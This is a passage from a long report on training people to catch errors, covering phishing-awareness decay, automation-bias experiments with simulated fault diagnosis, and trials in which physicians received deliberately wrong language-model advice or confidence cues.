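*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) measured how the effect of training faded at a German state surveying office. Employees attended a compulsory three-to-four-hour security tutorial that partly covered phishing. The researchers then asked different groups of employees, at different times, to sort 20 screenshots of emails, half phishing and half genuine.

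The employees' ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails (d′) averaged 1.11 before the tutorial and 2.13 immediately afterwards. They detected about 62% of phishing emails before and 80% after. Their general readiness to call an email phishing did not change significantly. The researchers excluded four other participants, who had labelled every email as phishing.

After four months, d′ had fallen to 1.60, still clearly better than before the tutorial. After six months, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Short reminders using a text, a video or interactive examples raised performance again, but a very short text did not. The longer text and the interactive examples also made people more likely to suspect any email, which explains part of the increase in detection after those reminders. Six months later, the groups given the three successful reminders still did better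 than staff had before the tutorial, although only 12 to 17 people remained in each group.

This test measured skill under favourable conditions, since participants knew they were looking for phishing and had nothing else to do. Its results make the San Diego finding on annual courses more informative. Staff who had just finished the San Diego course did not click less than those who had taken it ten months earlier. If the course had taught a skill that faded over six months, and staff had used that skill at work, the recently trained group should have clicked less. The course may have been weaker than the German tutorial, or staff may not have applied its lessons to their email.

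### From phishing emails to AI answers

Everyday users of AI resemble these employees. Most of what they see is sound, their attention is on the task, and checking takes time they would rather spend on something else. A nurse who asks an AI system to summarize a patient's notes, for example, wants to get to the patient. The interviews in Switzerland suggest that teaching such users more warning signs will do little if they already know the signs but aren't looking for them.

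Some differences favour the AI user. A criminal writes a phishing email to deceive and can keep whatever wording works best, whereas an AI system's errors are not usually designed to deceive. The user has also chosen to ask a question, so they may have some idea of what a sensible answer would look like. Someone who receives an unexpected email about vacation policy has less to compare it with.

Other differences make the AI user's position harder. An employee can pass a phishing test without noticing anything wrong, just by not opening the email. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees opened only about 35% of the emails for which the software tracked opens. Reporting an email is better evidence of detection, and at the financial technology firm only 9.6% of employees did so. Someone who asks an AI system a question is waiting for the answer and will probably use it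 unless something looks wrong. Errors in the answer may also be harder to check. A careful reader can often check a phishing link's false address in seconds, but a nurse may be unable to tell an invented dose in a fluent summary from a correct one without opening the original record.

Training people at the moment they make a mistake would be difficult to copy for AI output. A hospital knows who clicked on a fake phishing email because it wrote the email, but usually nobody knows when a user has accepted a wrong AI answer. An employer could plant errors in some answers and show a lesson to anyone who accepted one, but it would have to withdraw each accepted error before it reached a patient or customer, whereas a click on a fake phishing link does no harm. The lesson would also miss anyone who happened not to accept a planted error.

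The phishing trials therefore suggest that an annual online course in AI literacy would do little to change how often busy people accept wrong answers. Lessons on where language models fail are more specific than most security courses and need their own trials. Those trials should test people on many kinds of error. Click rates in San Diego varied from email to email, so a result from one conspicuous mistake could be as unrepresentative as the click rate from the Outlook email alone.

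Employers can also limit the damage when training fails. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, the researchers recommend two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These can protect an employee who has already been fooled. A similar safeguard for AI would check every dose in a generated summary against the patient's record and block the summary if any differed, whether or not the nurse had noticed the error.

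## Letting operators practise with automation that fails

Most staff who clicked on a simulated phishing email got a page of advice that they barely read. Trainers can also let people make mistakes with an automated aid before they rely on it at work. For example, a hospital can give a nurse twenty practice AI summaries of patients' notes, let her accept one with a wrong dose and then show her the original record, instead of just telling her that the summaries sometimes contain wrong doses.

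There is good reason to expect practice to work better than a warning. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe a cycle in which each correct answer from an aid makes people trust it more and check it less. Because the aid is usually right, skipped checks usually do no harm, so people skip more of them. The researchers expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

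### A simulated spacecraft

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this idea in several experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within safe limits until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. Participants could accept the diagnosis immediately or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had to click to open each reading, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

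The software logged every click, so the researchers could compare the readings a person opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis. If a diagnosis took four readings to verify and someone opened three of them, that person scored 0.75. The score doesn't measure whether the person paid attention to the readings.

One of the first experiments, in 2008, had 24 participants. Some met wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that the aid could fail. In the later test, the first group checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. Still, 21% of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. That is five people, too few to say much about whether practice also reduced these errors.

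### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

An aid can fail by missing a fault or by giving wrong advice about one. To catch missed faults, people have to watch the system even when there is no alarm, and to catch wrong advice, they have to check the diagnosis after an alarm. Radiologists face both problems, because software can leave a tumour unmarked or label a harmless cyst as cancer.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether practice with missed faults helps with both. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow instructions. For about half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they noticed the misses. The others trained with an aid that caught and correctly diagnosed all ten. Both groups were explicitly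 warned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
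| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice greatly improved students' detection of the first fault that the automation missed. By the second, the students who had only been warned had almost caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The practice therefore prevented one mistake, but that could still justify the training, since the first fault that automation misses in a real plant or hospital might kill someone.

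Practice with missed faults did not make students check diagnoses more carefully, and about three-quarters of them followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. The two groups' results on that last fault are hard to compare, because by then the aid had missed two faults for everyone. But the groups had also checked diagnoses equally thoroughly during the first nine faults, before the aid failed. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite training, in which students practised with wrong diagnoses. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

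Another team found a similar limit after a longer delay. It trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system, with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults or sometimes misdiagnosed them. In a three-hour test a week later, people who had practised with missed faults were very likely to rely on the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Across the experiment, overreliance caused far more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

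Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. They also regard this narrow effect as partly desirable, because people can distrust one function without giving up on the whole system. But it gives trainers more to cover, since a nurse who has practised finding wrong doses in AI summaries may still not think to look for an allergy that the summary leaves out.

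### How long one failure stays with people

The largest of the Berlin experiments tested how long the effect of a single failure lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues reported it first, and Manzey and colleagues later published a fuller account. The 88 participants, all engineering students, spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid and had to pass a test before continuing. They then practised briefly with the aid, which made no errors, and were warned to cross-check every diagnosis.

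For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then received either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. This table shows how many people followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
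| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing one automation failure raised the detection rate from about 80% to 95%. The difference is statistically significant, but would not have been if one more person in the group that had experienced the failure had followed the wrong diagnosis.

Nearly all of the difference also comes from the half-hour sessions. After two hours of correct diagnoses, three people who had not experienced an earlier failure made the mistake, compared with two who had. The groups are too small to show whether the benefit lasted.

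There is better evidence that the checking lasted. In the two-hour sessions, people who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly over time. Trust in the aid fell sharply among those who had seen it fail, then slowly recovered as the aid kept working. Anyone judging by trust alone would therefore have thought the effect was wearing off, when people were still checking almost everything.

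### Looking without noticing

More checking did not always lead people to notice errors. Of the 11 people who followed the last wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened all of them. The researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked what the readings had been. Four of the five who had opened every necessary reading could not recall them correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

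Manzey and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem in an earlier experiment, where 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to check it. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it moved through the readings at their usual speed. The people who missed it seem to have kept up the routine from their training without really taking in the numbers.

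Counting checks is an unreliable way for employers to measure oversight. A claims handler can open the original file before approving an AI summary without comparing the two, and her check will still be counted. Training with automation that fails might teach the same habit if it rewards people for opening the right files without also testing whether they found the error.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

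The Berlin results seem to conflict with a widely cited review. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Manzey had worked on the Berlin experiments, so he and Parasuraman are very unlikely to have overlooked that research.

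The experiments mostly support the review on instructions. All 88 participants in the largest one had been told to always cross-check the aid, yet a fifth of those who had never seen it fail followed its wrong diagnosis. In the experiment where the automation missed faults, most of the students who had only received a warning overlooked the first such fault.

Practice with failures made people check more, and in the largest experiment it also reduced errors. A few people still followed wrong advice after experiencing an earlier failure. The conclusion about training is therefore right if "prevent" means "eliminate," but too pessimistic if it means no training helps. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues themselves suggested that training programmes might include practical experience of failures.

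The review's explanation of automation bias also suggests why practice has limits. The review attributes most of the bias to how people direct their attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the system, and training changes only the person. In the earlier of Manzey and colleagues' two experiments, participants opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average, but they checked less thoroughly when a fault was complex and they had to adjust the system to test the aid's diagnosis, especially if the aid also carried out the repairs. An employer that wants more checking may therefore need to make checking easier as well as train people to do it.

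In the experiments, people who had seen an aid fail in a particular way checked that function more, at least for a couple of hours, and were more likely to catch the next failure of the same kind. They didn't become generally better at overseeing automation. The participants were mostly students working for a few hours, whereas overreliance at work can develop over months or years.

Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how many correct diagnoses participants rejected, so it is also unclear how often practice leads people to reject good advice. This was probably a small problem in the simulation, because the readings usually showed whether the aid was right. A person checking a language model's legal argument or medical advice often has no equally decisive evidence to consult, so extra suspicion could lead them to reject good answers more often.

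### Practice with AI systems

Some AI users see only correct output at first, which is the opposite of failure training. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

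Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist began with the same run of correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much that start contributed to the drop. But a hospital that introduces a tool by demonstrating its successes gives staff a similar first impression.

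The results also suggest that people learn little from errors they do not notice. The radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in the second set, yet the inexperienced ones gave the wrong rating in about four out of five of those cases. In the spacecraft simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so participants soon found out that something was wrong. By contrast, someone who accepts an invented citation from a language model may never find out that it is fake.

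*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people could use AI to generate diagrams. The researchers made the AI produce errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, and people who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, though one might expect failures at simple tasks to put people off more. The experiment measured reliance, so its results don't show whether seeing errors made people better at telling good diagrams from bad ones.

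There is still little direct evidence on whether practising with errors makes users of language models or clinical AI better checkers weeks later. A hospital could test this with old cases whose correct answers it knows. One group of nurses would practise on AI summaries, some with wrong doses or missing allergies and many with no errors, and would learn the right answer after each decision. A comparison group would get the same summaries with the errors corrected, and a warning that AI can be wrong. A month later, both groups would check new summaries, some containing the practised kinds of error, some containing new kinds, and enough containing none to count false alarms.

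## Physicians trained in AI literacy who were given wrong AI advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for a test much like the one proposed for nurses, except that all the physicians had already completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. It was several times longer than the half-day appraisal workshop in England, although only part of it dealt with judging answers.

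In the trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional medical references and, if they wanted, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. A randomly chosen half saw ChatGPT's original, error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

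Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had seen the errors. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against each one, and sensible next steps. They also recorded whether the leading diagnosis was right.

| Measure | Correct advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |
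| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points | −26.6 to −10.0 |

These averages understate the harm because they include three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who received wrong advice on the other three chose the right leading diagnosis about 62% of the time, roughly 29 percentage points below the comparison group.

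About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors. If wrong advice had no effect on those who didn't read it, the loss among those who did was closer to 41 points. Neither figure measures how often physicians detected wrong advice, because a physician can reject a wrong recommendation and still settle on a wrong diagnosis, or reach the right one without opening the recommendation.

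The trial was small, with 44 participants. The researchers had planned for 25 in each group, which they expected to be enough to detect a difference of eight points, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025). The published interval is about as narrow as it would be if all 264 answers had come from different people. Since answers from the same physician tend to be similar, the true uncertainty may be somewhat greater. But the estimated loss is nearly five times its standard error, so a wider interval would probably still exclude zero.

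### The missing untrained group

Everyone in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training and had access to AI advice. The trial shows that the training did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice. It cannot show whether the training reduced that harm, because there was no untrained group for comparison. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on the same cases, the training halved the harm. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only 10, it increased the harm, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the tool.

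Adding untrained physicians to both halves of the trial would settle this, but the trial would need to be much larger. Based on the existing trial's precision, it would need about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if training had cut the loss from 21 points to 14.

Another trial can only roughly substitute for the missing untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an experiment in Pakistan with 60 AI-trained physicians, 58 of whom finished. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional references scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. In the United States, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a similar comparison with 50 physicians without first giving them an AI course. The median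 scores were nearly the same, 76% with a model and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

The American physicians scored 74% without any help, so they had much less room to improve. The trials also differed in country, cases and the doctors' experience, so together they are only limited evidence that training makes AI far more useful to doctors. Neither trial inserted errors into the advice.

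In the Pakistani trial without seeded errors, the language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. The physicians must have rejected some good advice, asked for it badly or not asked for it at all. Trained physicians thus seem to have relied on AI too little in this trial and too much in the one with seeded errors.

Advice that is wrong half the time may still be better than none. The physicians who saw seeded errors averaged 73.3%, far above the 42.6% averaged by physicians who worked without AI in a separate trial. But the cases in the two trials may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. Including a no-advice group in the same trial would test this directly.

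In a trial described by EndoAI (2026), a medical news service, investigators randomly assigned 111 medical students to see no explanation, correct AI explanations or misleading ones while they answered 25 exam questions. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* attributes the trial to Teng and colleagues. The students had not begun their main clinical rotations, and those without explanations got only 21% right, about what guessing would achieve on questions with five options. They had little knowledge for a misleading explanation to override, so they are a poor stand-in for qualified physicians. The conclusion quoted by EndoAI recommends "building learners' critical appraisal skills," which the trial did not test.

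### Other studies of AI training

In a pilot study, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI. Like the trial in Pakistan, the study had no untrained group. After the lecture, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and the other 94 showed no change in accuracy. The students who had done worst without AI gained the most.

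The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues concluded that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are only indirect evidence for this, because a student can correctly report that the AI changed her mind without knowing whether it was for the better. But they suggest that asking staff how much they rely on AI would not reveal who relies on it wrongly.

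No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to AI-literacy training or no training and then given both groups wrong AI advice. The closest study, *Tool and Tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), assigned 336 medical students to use AI while learning to diagnose lung cancer, while making diagnoses, or both. The students learned about cancer with AI's help, rather than learning about the faults of AI as they would in AI-literacy training.

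Until someone runs such a trial, the results from Pakistan are not a good reason for hospitals to introduce or scrap a 20-hour course.

### Is the harm specific to AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that any inaccurate information harms reasoning. If so, physicians would also have done worse after reading a colleague's mistaken note, and the lower scores in Pakistan do not show that physicians are especially vulnerable to errors from AI. The trial could not test this, because it attributed all the wrong advice to ChatGPT.

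*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-ray cases with written advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts produced all of the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

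Radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points lower. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much.

This supports the objection as an explanation of what happened in Pakistan. It also suggests that "overreliance" is a safer term than "automation bias", because the scores do not show whether physicians failed to check the advice or checked it against the patient's symptoms and found it persuasive.

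The objection changes little for oversight, however, because a doctor who is supposed to catch a system's errors has to catch them whether or not a colleague's errors would have fooled her equally. Wrong AI advice is also a larger practical problem because one system can give the same wrong answer to every doctor who describes a similar patient, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask him. The X-ray study used short advice written by people, so it could not test whether a language model's fluent prose makes errors more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

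The objection matters more for what a course should teach. If people are vulnerable to wrong information from any source, lessons about how language models work may miss the main problem, and a habit of forming one's own view first may help more. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians resisted wrong AI advice fairly well but deferred to it more when they saw it before forming their own judgement. In the Pakistan trial, physicians could open the AI's recommendation whenever they liked. The trial would have been more informative if it had required half of them to write down a diagnosis first.

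Gaube and colleagues suggested that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, which would give hospitals a reason to select overseers instead of training everyone. Their evidence is thin. About 28% of the radiologists were right on both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% were wrong on both. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of getting each case right, about 25% would still have been in each group.

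### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) next tested a change to what trained physicians see while they work. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI literacy assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time every physician received the same ones.

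The researchers randomly assigned some of the physicians to see two additional cues. The first, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second, below it, was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. This rating was the average of confidence scores for the recommendation from three language models, each from a different developer.

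ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives the planned thresholds. The light would be red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 85%, for example, confidence ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% from three models would average 75% and turn the light red. If two of the ratings were 95%, the third would have to be below 65% to turn the light red, and a smaller drop would change only the displayed number.

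Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw only the recommendations. The effect could therefore range from barely noticeable to about as large as the loss from wrong advice in the 2025 trial.

The gain of 7.6 percentage points does not show that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the two trials differed in model, errors and planned scoring. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, the best leading diagnosis earned 18 points in the traffic-light trial, while each plausible diagnosis or supporting finding earned one. The plan for the earlier trial gave the best leading diagnosis two points. If physicians gave one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the leading diagnosis made up 18 of 30 possible points in the traffic-light trial and two of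 23 in the earlier one. On the 30-point scale, a gain of 7.6 percentage points equals one more correct leading diagnosis in about eight cases.

### When the rating models share the error

The light can warn about an error only if at least one of the rating models detects it. The registration names three raters from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations, so the rating the physicians saw came partly from the model under review and was not fully independent.

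This probably did little damage in the trial, because the researchers had deliberately inserted the errors, and GPT-5.1 could detect errors that it would not have made itself. The trial therefore tested the light under favourable conditions. In a hospital, the wrong recommendations would be GPT-5.1's own, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly.

The other two models may not be independent either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations are probably lower for diagnosis, because the written description of a patient usually contains the clues to the right answer, while an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared large numbers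 of models on standard tests, also found that models often gave the same wrong answer. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, so replacing the raters with better models might not make them more independent.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a study of 2,133 written medical cases in which language models' errors were more like one another than like physicians' errors. A physician's judgement is therefore a more independent check on ChatGPT than another language model is, and a light that persuades her to set her judgement aside would remove the better check.

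To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ChatGPT gives 100 wrong recommendations, and Claude and Gemini would each endorse 20 of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would endorse about four of the same recommendations. If Gemini endorsed 60% of the errors that Claude endorsed, both would endorse 12, three times as many. Those 12 would probably be concentrated in unusual or ambiguous cases, where a doctor most needs a warning.

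The rating models also saw ChatGPT's recommendation before judging it. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when the model went second, compared with 3% when it went first. A light might therefore be more reliable if each rating model diagnosed the patient without seeing ChatGPT's answer, and software then compared the results.

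A hospital would find it hard to confirm that its rating models fail independently. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often a clinician and a model are wrong on the same case, and reject the pairing if this happens more than 1.2 times as often as it would if their errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because the estimates are imprecise. Even with 20,000 cases, it would pass only 60% of the time. The same calculation applies to two models with similar error rates.

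### What false reassurance does

If all three models miss an error, the light will usually be orange, because green requires complete confidence from each of them, but the doctor will still see a high number beside a wrong recommendation. Qazi and colleagues' results don't show how physicians respond to this, but a study of a different signal suggests that the high number could be worse than no signal.

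Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer. In 48 instances, a physician had been right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 instances (92%) when no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when a source did.

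The study did not randomly assign how convincing the sources looked, so some of this gap may reflect the physicians' own certainty. Those who were sure the AI was wrong may also have been quicker to dismiss its sources. Still, convincing sources usually accompany correct answers, so they can plausibly mislead people when the answer is wrong. Physicians' overall accuracy in the same study rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the average did not show this danger.

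A light that fails to flag some errors can still do more good than harm. Suppose doctors reject 60% of wrong recommendations without a light, 85% when the light is red, and 40% when it wrongly indicates that the advice is reliable. The light then increases the share they reject overall if it turns red for at least 45% of wrong recommendations, although they reject fewer of the ones it doesn't flag. A hospital could avoid some of this harm by using the light only for common conditions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful AI predictions altogether reduced harm overall but led to more missed conditions.

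Doctors also have to keep paying attention to the colours after the novelty wears off, which a single 75-minute session can't test. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed a system in ordinary clinics that rated clinicians' own decisions, rather than AI advice, as red, yellow or green. Over time, fewer visits triggered a red alert, which suggests that the clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, and the researchers thought these clinicians might have been generally disengaged.

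### Better discrimination or more caution?

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives one average for all six cases, without separating the three wrong recommendations from the three correct ones, so the 7.6-point gain has several possible explanations. The invented patterns below would each produce the same result in the trial, but very different results in a hospital where only 5% of the advice was wrong.

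| Possible effect of the cues | Change when advice is wrong | Change when advice is right | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians follow less wrong advice | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Physicians distrust all advice more | +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −3.6 |
| Physicians do better on every case | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

If physicians became more distrustful of all advice, this would look like a success in the trial only because half the recommendations were wrong. Such general distrust is plausible because green was reserved for complete confidence, so most correct recommendations may have carried an orange light, which the researchers intended as a signal to stay vigilant. If the red light appeared mainly on wrong recommendations, it would instead help physicians direct their suspicion to the right cases.

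The benchmark figure might have improved physicians' performance on every case by leading more of them to open ChatGPT's optional recommendations. The same physicians saw both the figure and the light, so the trial cannot show which of the two helped.

If physicians did become better at separating wrong advice from right, it would be largely because of the light, which supplies a judgement they would otherwise have to make themselves and seem to find difficult. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu asked ten physicians in Japan to decide whether an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses contained the right one. It did in half of the 20 cases, so guessing would have been correct 50% of the time, and the physicians were correct 61.5% of the time. Their own diagnoses were right in 41.5% of cases,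 compared with 46% for ten physicians who were not asked to judge the list. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The traffic light therefore helps physicians while they are using it, but the benefit may disappear once it is removed. It does not rely on them remembering a lesson, as training that exposes people to an aid's failures does. Researchers could test whether the light also teaches physicians anything by removing it after a month and checking whether they still catch more errors than colleagues who never used it.

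Existing data could answer the question about caution much sooner. Chanda and colleagues recorded each physician's answer before and after the AI's advice, so they could count good and bad changes separately. The advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. Qazi and colleagues did not record a diagnosis before the advice, but they know which three recommendations were wrong. They plan, according to their registration, to compare the cues' effect across colours, and they have promised to release the participants' anonymized data when a journal publishes the trial. Anyone could then compare the two groups' scores on the three correct recommendations. If the physicians who saw the light did worse on those, at least some of the gain came from greater caution.

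## Lessons that teach users where language models fail

A traffic light marks which recommendation a physician should doubt. A lesson could give people some of that knowledge in advance by teaching them which kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong. Such a lesson would be narrower than the 20-hour course in general AI literacy that the physicians in Pakistan had taken, and it should be easier to act on. If a paralegal learns that her firm's model often miscalculates filing deadlines, she can check every date and spend less time on everything else.

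### Turning a model's errors into lessons

Someone first has to find out where the model fails. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-stage method that automates much of this work.

First, the researchers collect answers from people working alone and from people who can see the AI's answer, and compare both with the correct answers. Software then groups similar examples and looks for groups in which people would do better by relying on the AI more, or less, than they usually do. A language model describes each group in words, and people learn these descriptions as lessons. Finally, the researchers test whether the lessons improve people's decisions.

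A usable description can take several attempts. In one of the researchers' examples, the software had grouped road pictures that showed empty highways at night. The language model first described them as highways at night in various kinds of weather, because the captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. The software then searched outside the group for pictures that matched this description too closely, and found a busy city street at night. After another round of corrections, the description specified a clear and uncongested highway.

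In each lesson, the learner sees an example with the AI's output, answers it, and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the larger group of examples it belongs to, how accurate people and the AI are on that group, and whether to use the AI for it. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested such lessons with online workers on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred road picture contained a traffic light. An image model was right 78% of the time, and people working alone were right 72% of the time. The model's accuracy ranged from 62% on pictures with one to four traffic lights to 90% on pictures with more than five. Lessons made people working with the model 5.2% more accurate than people who had none.

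The other task used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that was right 69% of the time. The lessons had no effect, even though the researchers had deliberately included subjects on which GPT-3.5 was unusually strong or weak, so there should have been something to teach. When the researchers skipped the lessons and displayed advice beside each question on whether to use or ignore the AI, people did worse.

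### How many errors a lesson can cover

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed with a language model. They began by defining two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. Both apply to a group of questions with something in common, such as a topic:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

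error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

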